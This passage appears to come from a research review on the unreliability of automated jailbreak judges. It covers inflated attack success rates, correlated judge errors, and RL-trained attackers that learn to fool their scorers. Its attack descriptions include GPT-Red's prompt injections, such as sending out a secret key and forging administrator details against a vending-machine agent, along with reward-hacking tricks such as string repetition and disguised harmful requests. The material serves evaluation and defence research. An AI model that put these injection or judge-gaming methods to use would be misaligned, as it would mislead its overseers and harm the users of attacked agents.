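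The batches of labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* add up to 6,642, but the paper also gives the total as 6,442. Its abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives 6,642. The paper swaps two percentages as well, describing 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The counts must be right, because the paper reports that the number of replies falls with each level from 1 to 5, so the top three levels can't contain more than 60% of the replies.

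Only 22% of the replies that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful, even though the labellers counted partial and heavily hedged answers as harmful. That figure pools all the attacks and targets, so it would have been different if the team had labelled a different mix.

The team then tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier) on 2,746 of the labelled replies. These were chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of target and attack, which means guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. On replies to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. Changing the score above which a judge calls a reply harmful didn't help much. If you pick one harmful and one harmless reply at random, a useful judge should nearly always give the harmful one the higher score. For replies from Llama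 3.1 8B, JailJudge did so between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

The labels also made it possible to compare replies from different stages of an attack. Human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly level as the search went on, and the judges didn't become more accurate. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that the attacks mainly get past refusals and do little to make the resulting answers more harmful. Their filter probably contributes to this result, as they acknowledge. StrongREJECT had already removed most of the refusals, including those from early in the search, so much of the improvement from an attack would not show up.

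### One classifier, three accuracies

HarmBench's classifier looks much better in other audits. *JailbreakBench* (2024) compared its labels with those of three experts on 200 replies and found 78% agreement. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured 90% accuracy on 596 replies.

The choice of samples probably accounts for most of the difference between the two audits' results. If a classifier is right on all 900 of the obvious refusals and jailbreaks in a set of 1,000 replies, and on half of the 100 hard ones, its accuracy is 95% on the whole set but 50% on the hard replies. Gao's replies came from the set that HarmBench's developers had assembled to validate the classifier. Schwinn and colleagues used only replies that one judge had already flagged as jailbreaks, which excluded nearly all the easy refusals.

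"Coin flip" is therefore a fair description of how these judges do on contested replies, but not of how they would do on everything a model writes. Contested replies matter more to a tester checking the results of a search, because a search returns only what its judge has flagged. But this sample contains only replies that StrongREJECT flagged, so a judge with the same blind spots will look especially bad on it. That judge might have looked better if Llama Guard had chosen the sample.

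The four judges were also fairly old, and there is some evidence that better ones existed. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that GPT-4 matched the majority vote of three people on 96 of 100 replies. The three people almost never disagreed, so the replies were probably easy to judge. *JailMeter* (2026) used a harder set of 330 replies, none of them refusals, and its judge was still 97% accurate. That judge looks for specific evidence in the reply that the target gave a complete answer to the harmful request. However, the same team built both the judge and the test. Neither result shows how well the judge would do on replies that a search had selected for fooling it.

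High agreement can also mislead when the labelled set contains a shortcut. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), give the example of a set in which 80% of the safe replies include an apology. A judge that only looks for apologies would agree with the human labels most of the time, but it would misjudge a model that refuses without apologising, or one that apologises and then helps anyway.

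A poor judge can have high accuracy when jailbreaks are rare. If 21% of replies are jailbreaks, a judge that never flags anything is right 79% of the time. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) therefore also reports the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and equals 1 for a perfect judge. On human-labelled StrongREJECT replies with that share of jailbreaks, ordinary language-model judges scored between 0.07 and 0.58, depending on the model. The paper's own method scored between 0.61 and 0.69, so it still made many errors.

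### Correcting a success rate for the judge's mistakes

In the main example of *A Coin Flip for Safety*, best-of-N had the highest attack success rate. It had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues corrected each attack's rate by multiplying it by the share of its flagged replies that people had labelled harmful.

This is strong evidence that the original ranking was unreliable, but the corrected ranking has a problem too. The correction multiplies the ASR, which is a share of requests, by the precision, which is a share of flagged replies. In the example with 100 requests, the ASR was 100% and the precision about 4%, so the correction would give about 4%, although 63 of the requests had at least one real success among their 1,000 attempts. Multiplying is right if the search reports one flagged reply per request and the tester wants to know how many of those are real. But the product can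 be far too low as an estimate of how many requests the attack can break. The error is likely to be largest for best-of-N, which makes the most attempts and so can collect the most flagged replies per request.

The team's advice is to collect several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If a flagged reply has a probability $p$ of being real and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ flagged replies is real is

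$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p=0.22$ and independent errors, ten flagged replies to a request have a 92% chance of including at least one that is real. But if every flagged reply is real for 22 out of 100 requests and false for the other 78, the precision is still 22%, and ten flagged replies to a request are no more likely to include a real one than a single flagged reply is. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Judge accuracy varied a great deal between requests in this audit, so at least some of the mistakes cluster by request. Collecting more replies helps most when a person then reads them.

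Nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT passed as safe, so the audit can't show how many real jailbreaks the judge missed, and its correction can only lower an ASR. The team skipped those replies because of the cost, since best-of-N can produce thousands of refusals for every reply worth reading. That seems reasonable for a study of false positives, but the missed jailbreaks may not be spread evenly across models. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues found in *Know Thy Judge* (2025) that changing only the style of the replies could raise a judge's false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points, so a model whose style misleads the judge could look much safer than it is.

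Other re-scoring exercises found less inflation. *JADES* (2025) breaks each harmful request into smaller questions, scores the answer to each one and adds up the scores. In an initial test, this method agreed with human labels on 98.5% of 400 replies. When *JADES* re-scored an attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 93% to 69%.

### Four judges and 596 replies

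For the main comparison, Gao used an existing set of replies that three people had each labelled, whether or not an automated judge had flagged them. This makes it possible to count missed jailbreaks as well as false alarms. Gao tested HarmBench's classifier and three small general-purpose models, each with the same short instruction to answer yes or no. The counts below are calculated from the precision and sensitivity Gao reports.

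| Who decided | Replies counted as jailbreaks | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 270 (45%) | – | – |
| HarmBench's classifier | 315 (53%) | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 (36%) | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 (8%) | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 18 (3%) | 88.9% | 5.9% |

On the same replies, a paper that used Qwen2.5 3B as its judge could report that attacks almost never work, while one that used HarmBench's classifier could report that they work more than half the time. *When Scanners Lie* found that the results of tools that scan models for vulnerabilities similarly depend on the evaluator. Replacing the evaluators in the attack categories where they disagreed and adding a verification step raised the scanner's reliability from 72% to 89%.

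Gao recommends multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, and this works well for HarmBench's classifier: 53% times 0.835 is 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. It fails for Qwen2.5 7B, where it turns 8% into slightly less than 8%. As Gao points out, a precision correction does nothing about missed jailbreaks. When each reply counts once, as here, the full correction is

$$\text{true rate}=\text{flagged rate}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{sensitivity}},$$

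which needs a sensitivity that the Coin Flip audit could not measure.

The 83.5% precision also applies only to a set in which nearly half the replies are real jailbreaks. HarmBench's classifier wrongly flagged 16% of harmless replies. With the same error rates, its precision would fall to 24% on a target where one reply in 20 is a real jailbreak.

The three small models are a weak comparison for the classifier. Gao gave them untuned instructions and only the first 512 tokens, about a page, of each reply. A frontier model with a careful prompt would almost certainly miss fewer jailbreaks.

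Gao also attacked the judges by taking replies they had correctly flagged and adding harmless text, such as a polite refusal at the beginning, while leaving the harmful text unchanged. Depending on the model, 57% to 100% of the small models' verdicts flipped to "no" under at least one of four such additions, and the refusal alone flipped 39% to 88%. Only 3.4% of the verdicts from HarmBench's classifier flipped, but a search that used its internal weights found additions that flipped 21 out of 30. Two people then read 80 of the flipped replies and found that all 80 were still harmful, although in two cases the opening refusal had initially misled one of the two readers.

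These attacks all hide real harm, so they mostly show how a judge can miss real weaknesses. A model that habitually apologises before complying could get a good safety score for the same reason. A search that maximises the judge's harm score instead pushes towards harmless replies that look harmful, and Gao didn't test how easily a judge mislabels those replies.

Judges also react to other surface features. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a testing tool from the research organisation RAND, changes a reply's wording or layout without changing its meaning and checks whether the verdict stays the same. Formatting, paraphrasing and extra length could all cause failures, and none of the four judges it tested was reliable in every setting.

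### Does a second judge help?

Noumi and colleagues found a scorer that counted refusals as jailbreaks because it looked for certain phrases. Scorers of this kind often look for an agreeable opening or the first line of a numbered list, and modern models routinely write both in harmless replies. Noumi and colleagues propose having a second judge check everything the scorer flags.

In Noumi and colleagues' earlier example, 45 of the scorer's 330 positives were real jailbreaks. A second judge that catches 85% of the real ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others would keep about 38 of the 45 real jailbreaks and 29 of the 285 false positives. Precision would rise from 14% to 57%, but about seven real jailbreaks would be missed. These figures are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured, and they require the two judges to make independent mistakes. A second judge that always repeated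 the scorer's mistakes would remove no false positives. Noumi and colleagues therefore want the second judge to differ in a way that matters, such as coming from another provider or looking at another kind of evidence, and say that using two prompts for the same model is not enough. They also warn that a target's reply can contain instructions addressed to the judge, so the judge must treat the reply only as text to examine.

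The labels from *A Coin Flip for Safety* show how much a second judge can help in practice. StrongREJECT had already flagged every reply in that audit as harmful, so the four other judges were in effect second judges. A judge with 50% accuracy on a set that is half harmful flags harmful and harmless replies equally often, so adding it leaves StrongREJECT's precision unchanged. One of the four had an accuracy of 59%. If such a judge flags 60% of the balanced set, it flags 69% of the harmful replies and 51% of the harmless ones. Adding it would raise the precision of StrongREJECT's positives from 22% to about 27%, far less than the fourfold improvement in the worked example.

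Schwinn and colleagues also checked whether agreement among the judges was a more useful signal and found that it was not. For several requests, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. On replies that all the other judges had misclassified, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. It would have stayed near 50% if the judges' mistakes had been independent. A tester who keeps only the unanimous findings may therefore be keeping replies that every judge misclassified.

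*ShallowDefend* (2026) compared the verdicts of several jailbreak judges and found only moderate correlations. This suggests that the judges differ, but a panel needs their mistakes to be independent, and judges can disagree about many replies while all getting the same group of replies wrong. Researchers need trusted labels to measure how much the judges' mistakes overlap.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had such labels for a related task, in which a judge sees two replies and picks the better one. They express shared mistakes as a smaller number of independent judges. If $n$ judges make mistakes with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, their votes contain about as much information as

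$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent ones. For ten judges made from five open models, $\bar\rho$ was 0.21 and $n_{\text{eff}}$ about 3.5. However large $n$ gets, $n_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $1/\bar\rho$, so more judges of the same kind would never be worth more than about five independent ones.

Better judges shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right more than 90% of the time on a general benchmark. Their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, they were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time. A majority vote of six frontier models and five open ones was right 71% of the time on the same pairs. On the general benchmark, though, the three frontier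 models did better without the open ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were worth even fewer independent judges, about 2.2. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of what the panel lost through shared mistakes.

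The studies suggest that a third frontier judge adds little to a second. Neither tested jailbreak verdicts, where correlations could be higher or lower. The replies also came from ordinary datasets, whereas a search rewarded for convincing a whole panel would, as with simulators, favour the mistakes its members share.

### A 100% success rate from the judge that steered the search

*REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports a 100% attack success rate on all 36 models it attacked. The attack evolves a population of 24 prompts by having a small language model rewrite and combine them. Another small model, Qwen3 8B, judges the target's replies. For each request, the search stops once Qwen judges a reply to be a successful jailbreak, and the paper also calculates its published success rate from Qwen's verdicts.

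Under these rules, a single false positive ends the search, and the request counts as solved. If Qwen wrongly accepted 2% of harmless replies, and its mistakes were independent, a population of 24 would contain at least one false success 38% of the time. The hardest request in the team's logs took 5,589 queries, which would produce more than 100 false successes at that rate. Qwen's real error rate is unknown, but an ASR of 100% is correct only if every reply counted as a success was a real one.

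Qwen's mistakes could also spread from one request to the next. In most runs, up to eight of the 24 starting prompts were ones Qwen had judged successful on earlier requests. More than half of the 211 requests with saved logs needed no evolution, because Qwen accepted a reply to one of the starting prompts. This is a good result if those prompts were real jailbreaks, but the search would also have reused any that had merely fooled Qwen.

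In one of two checks on Qwen's verdicts, Alotaibi and Ahmed rescored the accepted attacks from JailbreakBench and HarmBench using each benchmark's own judge instructions, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. They did not use the judge models that the benchmarks specify.

They also had GPT-4 and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model judge 365 saved replies from five of the 36 targets. All three judges, including Qwen, agreed on 80% of the replies, but on only 61% of those from Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the newer targets. The paper says that Qwen was the strictest judge and that GPT-4 was more permissive in 54 of their 60 disagreements. It concludes that using GPT-4 instead of Qwen would have raised the ASR.

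The paper's own table shows the opposite, with Qwen accepting the reply and GPT-4 rejecting it in those 54 cases. Overall, Qwen accepted 237 replies, Mistral 223 and GPT-4 189. Swapped columns can't explain the conflict, because switching them would give Qwen totals of 189 in one row and 223 in another for the same replies. The "success" and "refusal" labels could be reversed throughout, but then Qwen would have accepted only 35% of a sample that the team had drawn to be 70% successes, compared with 65% in the table as printed.

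So the table is probably right and the text wrong. In that case, GPT-4 rejected 23% of the replies that Qwen accepted, and Mistral rejected 10%. GPT-4 makes mistakes too, so these aren't false-positive rates. But Alotaibi and Ahmed call Qwen's strictness their strongest evidence that leniency did not inflate their results, and their data seem to show that Qwen was lenient.

They are otherwise frank about the limits of the rechecks. Rescoring accepted attacks can reveal false positives, and doing so with the benchmarks' instructions revealed none. It can't establish how many there are, because the judge in question chose which attacks to accept. Even a strict judge could have accepted some worthless replies, and the 365 replies came from only five targets. They also note that their ASR gives a vague, unusable answer the same credit as detailed instructions.

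Alotaibi and Ahmed think two checks on a sample of the solved requests would settle the matter: verdicts from a trusted judge that played no part in the search, and human labels. They consider this the most valuable next step for their own work, and say that until somebody does it, readers should treat every ASR in their paper as a measure of what Qwen accepted. *TRAP* (2026), an attack paper from the same month, included human labels of this kind. Three people independently judged every reply in a sample without seeing the automated verdicts.

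## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning, 2025 to 2026

The prompts in *REPRO* improved from round to round, but the model that wrote them stayed the same. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to favour the kinds of attempt that scored well. The attacker can then apply what it has learned, some of which may be about the judge, to requests it has never seen.

### Why training finds a judge's systematic errors

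Repeated sampling mostly turns up a judge's random errors, such as flagging 2% of harmless replies for no consistent reason. A trained attacker learns very little from those errors, because nothing it writes makes them more likely. But if the judge is wrong whenever a reply has a certain feature, the attacker can learn to elicit replies with that feature.

Many training programs subtract a penalty when the attacker drifts from its original way of writing. Let $r(x)$ be the average reward for attempt $x$, $\pi_0(x)$ the probability that the untrained attacker writes it, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The attacker that does best under these rules writes $x$ with probability

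$$\pi(x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

A smaller $\beta$ allows more drift. Suppose one attempt in 100 is a jailbreak that really works half the time, one in 10,000 uses a trick that fools the judge every time, and the rest fail.

| Kind of attempt | Chance of a reward | Share before training | Share at $1/\beta=9.2$ | Share at $1/\beta=13.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick that fools the judge | 100% | 0.01% | 33% | 90% |
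| Real jailbreak | 50% | 1% | 33% | 9% |
| Anything else | 0% | 98.99% | 33% | 1% |

Before training, 98% of the flagged attempts are real jailbreaks. In the last column, the judge flags 95% of all attempts, and only 5% of those are real. Real jailbreaks become more common at first, but then the trick replaces them because it earns more reward. A judge that also flagged 2% of all attempts at random would add about the same amount to every $r(x)$, which would leave these shares almost unchanged.

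### The overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured a similar rise and fall. It studied how the true quality of a language model's answers changes as the model optimises harder against an imperfect reward model. Having people rate every answer would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for them. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels, optimised against a proxy, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

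The proxy score kept going up, while the gold score rose and then fell. To describe the gold score, they measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original, using $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, and for reinforcement learning, the curves were roughly

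$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

with different values of $a$ and $b$ for each method. In both formulas, $a$ sets how quickly true quality improves at the start, and $b$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. The first curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and the second at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Larger proxies generally allowed a higher peak.

For best-of-$n$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is about $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which can be substituted into the first formula. With made-up values of $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, keeping the best of 6 answers by proxy score improves true quality by about 0.75. Keeping the best of 148 improves it by 1, the maximum. Keeping the best of 22,000 reduces the gain to 0.75, although that answer has a much higher proxy score than the other two.

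These curves describe a model that writes answers rather than attacks, and the gold model only stands in for human judgment. But if attackers follow the same pattern, the number of real weaknesses found will peak during training while the reported ASR keeps rising, and the ASR alone can't show when the peak occurred.

### How quickly models learn to exploit a judge

Some recent experiments use problems with known answers, so if the judge accepts a wrong answer, the error is definitely the judge's. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained models against language-model judges for 300 steps, with 256 answers per step. Every ten steps, the researchers measured how often the judge accepted a wrong answer of a given kind. They counted exploitation only when this rate was at least five percentage points above its starting value in two consecutive measurements, so errors the judge already made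 before training didn't count.

To check the method, they built a judge that accepted any answer without a box around the final result. The model began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers, fewer than 1% of the 38,400 the model had written by then. Another model, not seeded with the habit of omitting the box, gave only five such answers in 76,800 and never learned to exploit the flaw. The table above therefore shows where training leads if it goes on long enough. In a shorter run, an attacker may never try a rare trick often enough to learn it, though a more inventive attacker or a longer run could still find it.

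*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compared 12 combinations of model and judge. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations where the researchers recorded it, but accuracy on new problems did not improve by more than four percentage points in any of the 12. Rewarding correct answers directly raised one trained model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge seems to have been the obstacle for that model. It raised the other's by only 2.2 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero, so that model may have had little left to learn.

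Judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones tended to end up less heavily exploited. The correlation was −0.69, but with only 12 combinations, the plausible range was −0.94 to −0.14. It is less clear what determines how soon exploitation starts. One theory is that it starts sooner when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Two comparisons planned in advance contradicted this theory, but there were too few combinations to rule it out.

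*RLSR* (2025) also found that small judges were easy to exploit. The models in training quickly learned to win false approvals with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, though GPT-4o as judge resisted these tricks under several prompts. The paper raises the possibility that judges will improve faster than the methods for exploiting them, at least in formal reasoning. This may not extend to red-teaming, because a strong judge can check a calculation line by line but has no similar way to check whether a reply about a pathogen would work.

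### Repeating a string

Nasr and colleagues ran into reward hacking when they trained an attacker against StruQ, a defence meant to stop a model from following instructions hidden in its data. In the test, an attack succeeds if the model prints a certain phrase instead of doing its task. To give failed attempts partial credit, the team scored each one by the probability the target model assigned to the phrase.

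When the attacker could write both the phrase and the text around it, it soon learned to repeat one string many times. Language models tend to continue repeated patterns, so the string became very probable and the score went up. The high score was not evidence of a flaw in StruQ, because the target was copying earlier text rather than obeying a hidden instruction.

They recommend making the score match real-world success as closely as possible, and inspecting the attacks instead of relying on a single number. A complete match is hard to achieve, because the partial credit that helps a search get started also rewarded the repetition. Inspecting the attacks would have caught this case at once. Against another defence, Data Sentinel, the score stayed low and then jumped when the attacker found a few prompts that partly worked and refined them. That was a real bypass, but a score can jump the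 same way when an attacker discovers a flaw in the scoring.

For two of the jailbreak defences, the training score included the verdict of HarmBench's classifier, which tends to flag too many replies. The team's manual check of every attack was therefore an important part of the evidence. In their human competition, they also appointed people to rule on appeals after finding cases where the automatic check had failed. Appeals probably correct missed successes much better than false ones, since a contestant has no reason to appeal against a win.

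### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI published the largest project of this kind so far. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained from GPT-5.5, using roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI then used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6. Most of the work concerns prompt injection, with some on jailbreaks.

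The attacker trains in self-play, meaning the models it attacks (the defenders) learn at the same time. Each round goes as follows.

1. The program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks a place for the attack, usually the result of a tool call, and a goal, such as sending a secret key to a website.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, revises them and submits one. The program discards the trial runs.
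4. The program checks whether the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack gets a reward of zero.
5. The program inserts the attack and lets the defender carry on from that point.
6. Scoring rules written for the task check whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender still finished its original job.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The reward comes from a new run, so a draft that worked once by luck gets a low average reward. This removes much of the bias from keeping the best of many attempts, but it doesn't correct errors that the scoring rules produce every time.

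An attacker could cheat by editing things that no outsider controls, so the program lets it change only one tool result or a few unprivileged files, such as a downloaded market report. It can't change the user's standing instructions to the agent or the way a search tool works. If it replaces an image in a document, the new image must keep the facts the user's task requires. In some tasks the attack must also fit the tool's usual data format or stay below a maximum length. Unlike most outsiders, the attacker usually sees the user's latest message, and it sometimes sees the defender's full record after a trial and the probabilities the defender gave to each word.

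Ordinary code and language models enforce these limits. Code can measure length and format reliably, but a language model that decides whether an attack is legitimate is another judge, and the attacker has an incentive to get past it. Wallace and colleagues write that they assessed the checks qualitatively and made sure they were highly effective, but they don't report how often invalid attacks pass or legitimate ones are rejected. Measuring how often invalid attacks pass would not have taken a huge effort. If people read 300 randomly chosen attacks that had passed and found none invalid, the share of invalid attacks among all those that passed would very likely be below 1%.

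### Loopholes in GPT-Red's scoring rules

Examples in the paper's appendix show that valid attacks could still exploit the scoring. In one task, the developer's instructions forbid emojis, symbols and pictograms, and code checks the reply. The attacker asks for an answer in Chinese. If the defender complies, the code records a violation, although by "pictograms" the developer almost certainly means little pictures. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this.

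In another task, the rules tell the defender to report whichever car brand comes first in "the attacker's message". The attacker sends two labelled blocks, each containing a brand, and labels only the second as the attacker's message. The defender reports the second brand, which counts as a failure. This could be a real weakness, because the defender let an untrusted message redefine a term in the developer's rule. But a real developer would hardly call customers attackers, so the wording that this attack exploits may exist only in the test. Repeating the attack wouldn't reveal this problem, because the defender gave the wrong answer in 21 of 25 runs, across five versions of the attack tried five times each.

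Attacks like the one that asks for Chinese also make the results for GPT-5.6 harder to interpret. One of the benchmarks comparing it with GPT-5.1 consists of short attacks from a training run that specialised in ambiguities, including those in the reward function. A better score on that benchmark could mean that GPT-5.6 resists manipulation better, or that it has learned to interpret unclear rules the way the scoring code applies them.

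For jailbreaks, a language model scores the defender's reply by comparing it with a maximally harmful answer. The team added two filters to stop the attacker from exploiting this score. The first rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the defender's output would look harmful but tell the user nothing new. The second rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation, which should exclude much of the strange text that confused the classifier in Rainbow Teaming.

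Neither filter checks whether the reply meets the attacker's goal. In one of the paper's examples, the goal is a production method for a nerve agent, while the prompt asks about a fictional perfume of the same name. A reply could match the goal closely on quantities, equipment and heating times and still describe only how to make a perfume. The paper withholds the reply because of its harmful content, so readers can't tell how much of the goal it met.

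### GPT-Red outside its training tasks

Several results suggest that most of what GPT-Red learned exploits real weaknesses in the defenders rather than flaws in the test. In an early run against nine defenders, attacks that beat one often failed against the others. An attack that only fooled the scoring rules should have worked about equally well against all nine, so these attacks must have depended on something in the defender.

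The team also tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition that it had not trained on. They removed the human contestants' attacks and asked GPT-Red to write new ones against GPT-5.1, the defender in the original contest. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the contestants had, though Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack it would not consider. On ten other tasks, where the aim was to steal data from a coding agent, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easy ones, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the hard ones. Scoring was still automatic, so these tests show that the skill carries over to new tasks but not how precise the scores are.

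When the team replayed the human contestants' attacks against GPT-5.6, the scoring recorded one success, but a person who read it found that the scoring was wrong. One case is too few for an estimate, but it fits the precision formula, which predicts that most findings against a well-defended target will be errors.

The most convincing test involved a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that the company Andon Labs had built. The agent talks to customers on Slack, orders stock and sets prices. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to get the agent to order an item worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three. Against the real agent, it used forged details to make its message appear to come from a trusted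 administrator.

A price change can be checked without a language model, so the test is close to what the roboticists did when they loaded an evolved controller onto a real robot. It checks the judge and the environment together, but it covers only one agent and three goals. The paper doesn't report what share of the attacks that worked in the simulation also worked on the real machine, which one would need to know to estimate how many of GPT-Red's other findings are real.

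### Checking that the attack still asks for the right thing

Other teams have tried simpler safeguards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, first trained an attacker using only the verdicts of a judge, the safety classifier Qwen3Guard. The reward was 1 for an unsafe reply, ½ for a controversial one and 0 for a safe one. As the reward rose, the attacks had less and less to do with the original requests. One request was for a social security number, but the attacker's prompt contained only rules for formatting the reply and still earned a high reward.

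They then added a gate to the reward:

$$R=\mathbf{1}\!\left[\operatorname{sim}(a,r)>\tau\right]\cdot R_{\text{judge}},$$

where $\operatorname{sim}(a,r)$ measures how similar the attack $a$ is to the original request $r$. If the similarity is at or below the threshold $\tau$, the attack earns nothing. Earlier methods compared the request with the target's reply instead. Checking the attack is cheaper, because the program can reject a bad one before querying the target.

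The gate would stop the formatting trick, but it doesn't check the reply, so an attack can stay close to the request and get a harmless answer that the judge misreads. The gate can also reject real attacks that heavily disguise the request, so using it may mean fewer spurious findings but more missed weaknesses.

Zhang and colleagues scored the finished attacks with both Qwen3Guard and GPT-4.1. The average success rate across five targets was 92.8% according to Qwen3Guard and 86.3% according to GPT-4.1. On GPT-5.1, the gap was 21 points. The attacks may have overfit to Qwen3Guard, or GPT-4.1 may be a stricter judge. Attacks developed by other teams provide a useful comparison because they did not come from this training run.

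| Attack | Average by Qwen3Guard | Average by GPT-4.1 | Gap | Gap on GPT-5.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' attacker | 92.8% | 86.3% | 6.5 | 21 |
| ICON | 90.2% | 84.7% | 5.5 | 19.5 |
| X-Teaming | 80.1% | 71.9% | 8.2 | 19 |
| ActorAttack | 75.4% | 40.9% | 34.5 | 38 |

The trained attacker's gap is about the same as those of ICON and X-Teaming, and far smaller than ActorAttack's. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from a difference in strictness between the judges, and there is little sign that the gated attacker learned to exploit Qwen3Guard specifically. Measuring the gate's contribution would have required scoring the ungated attacker with GPT-4.1 too.

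### Multiplying the scores

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made the judge's score harder to exploit. The judge, GPT-4.1, rates several qualities of a reply from 0 to 1 and multiplies the ratings. If a reply gets 0 for relevance and 1 for detail, the average is ½, but the product is 0. An attacker therefore can't make up for a zero on one quality with a high rating on another.

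Multiplying the scores helps only if the judge gets at least one of the low scores right. The formula could also reward a harmless answer, since by the paper's description a reply only has to be on topic and either harmful or detailed.

The team added fixed rules for tricks they had noticed. In longer conversations, the attacker often answered the harmful request itself instead of getting the target to do so. Attacks with code blocks, headings or numbered lists therefore score zero when those features suggest that the attacker has written the answer. When the defender was also being trained, it could evade the judge by switching languages, so a reply to an English request scores zero if more than 30% of its letters are non-Latin. Such rules work well against known tricks but, like the simulator repairs of the 1990s, don't stop tricks that nobody has noticed.

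GPT-4.1 was also the target for most of the attacker's training. The team scored the final results with HarmBench's classifier, which wasn't used in the rewards. Their best attacker succeeded on about 90% of requests against GPT-4.1 and on 82% to 93% against three models it hadn't trained on. Models that had their safeguards removed but weren't trained as attackers succeeded on only 11% to 55% against GPT-4.1 by the same classifier, so the classifier can't have been flagging everything.

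However, the trained attacker framed its requests with a narrow range of stories. If one of those stories misleads the classifier, the error will recur on every target and look like an attack that transfers well. Two recent methods for keeping the attacker's output varied did not solve the problem. They encouraged variety in word choice, but the stories stayed much the same.

### A different judge at test time

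Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, trained DialTree, an attacker that holds conversations of up to five turns. It tries several messages at each turn, creating a branching tree of conversations. A small safety classifier, HarmAug-Guard, scores each reply, and a conversation earns a reward of 1 if any reply scores above 0.5. The penalty for drifting was very weak at $\beta=0.001$, which would make the $1/\beta$ in the first table 1,000.

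The team chose HarmAug-Guard because it was fast and caught most harmful requests. On JailbreakBench, it wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless ones. If it made the same error on replies, independently at each turn, a conversation with five harmless replies would earn a reward 79% of the time. But the team had tested the classifier on requests and used it in training to score replies to harmful requests, where its error rate could be higher or lower.

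They also discarded branches that went off topic. A classifier compared each message with the original goal and estimated the probabilities that it followed from the goal, was neutral or contradicted it. The program discarded a message only if the first two probabilities added up to less than 0.9. A message about formatting rules would probably count as neutral and pass, so this filter is looser than the one Zhang and colleagues used. Even so, removing it lowered the success rate on three targets by 3.5 to 10 points.

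For the final results, GPT-4o rated every reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. By this measure, DialTree succeeded on 81.5% of requests, averaged over 12 targets, up from about 37% before reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the attacker learned more than how to exploit HarmAug-Guard's quirks, because GPT-4o's ratings didn't affect the rewards. However, the two judges could still share some errors.

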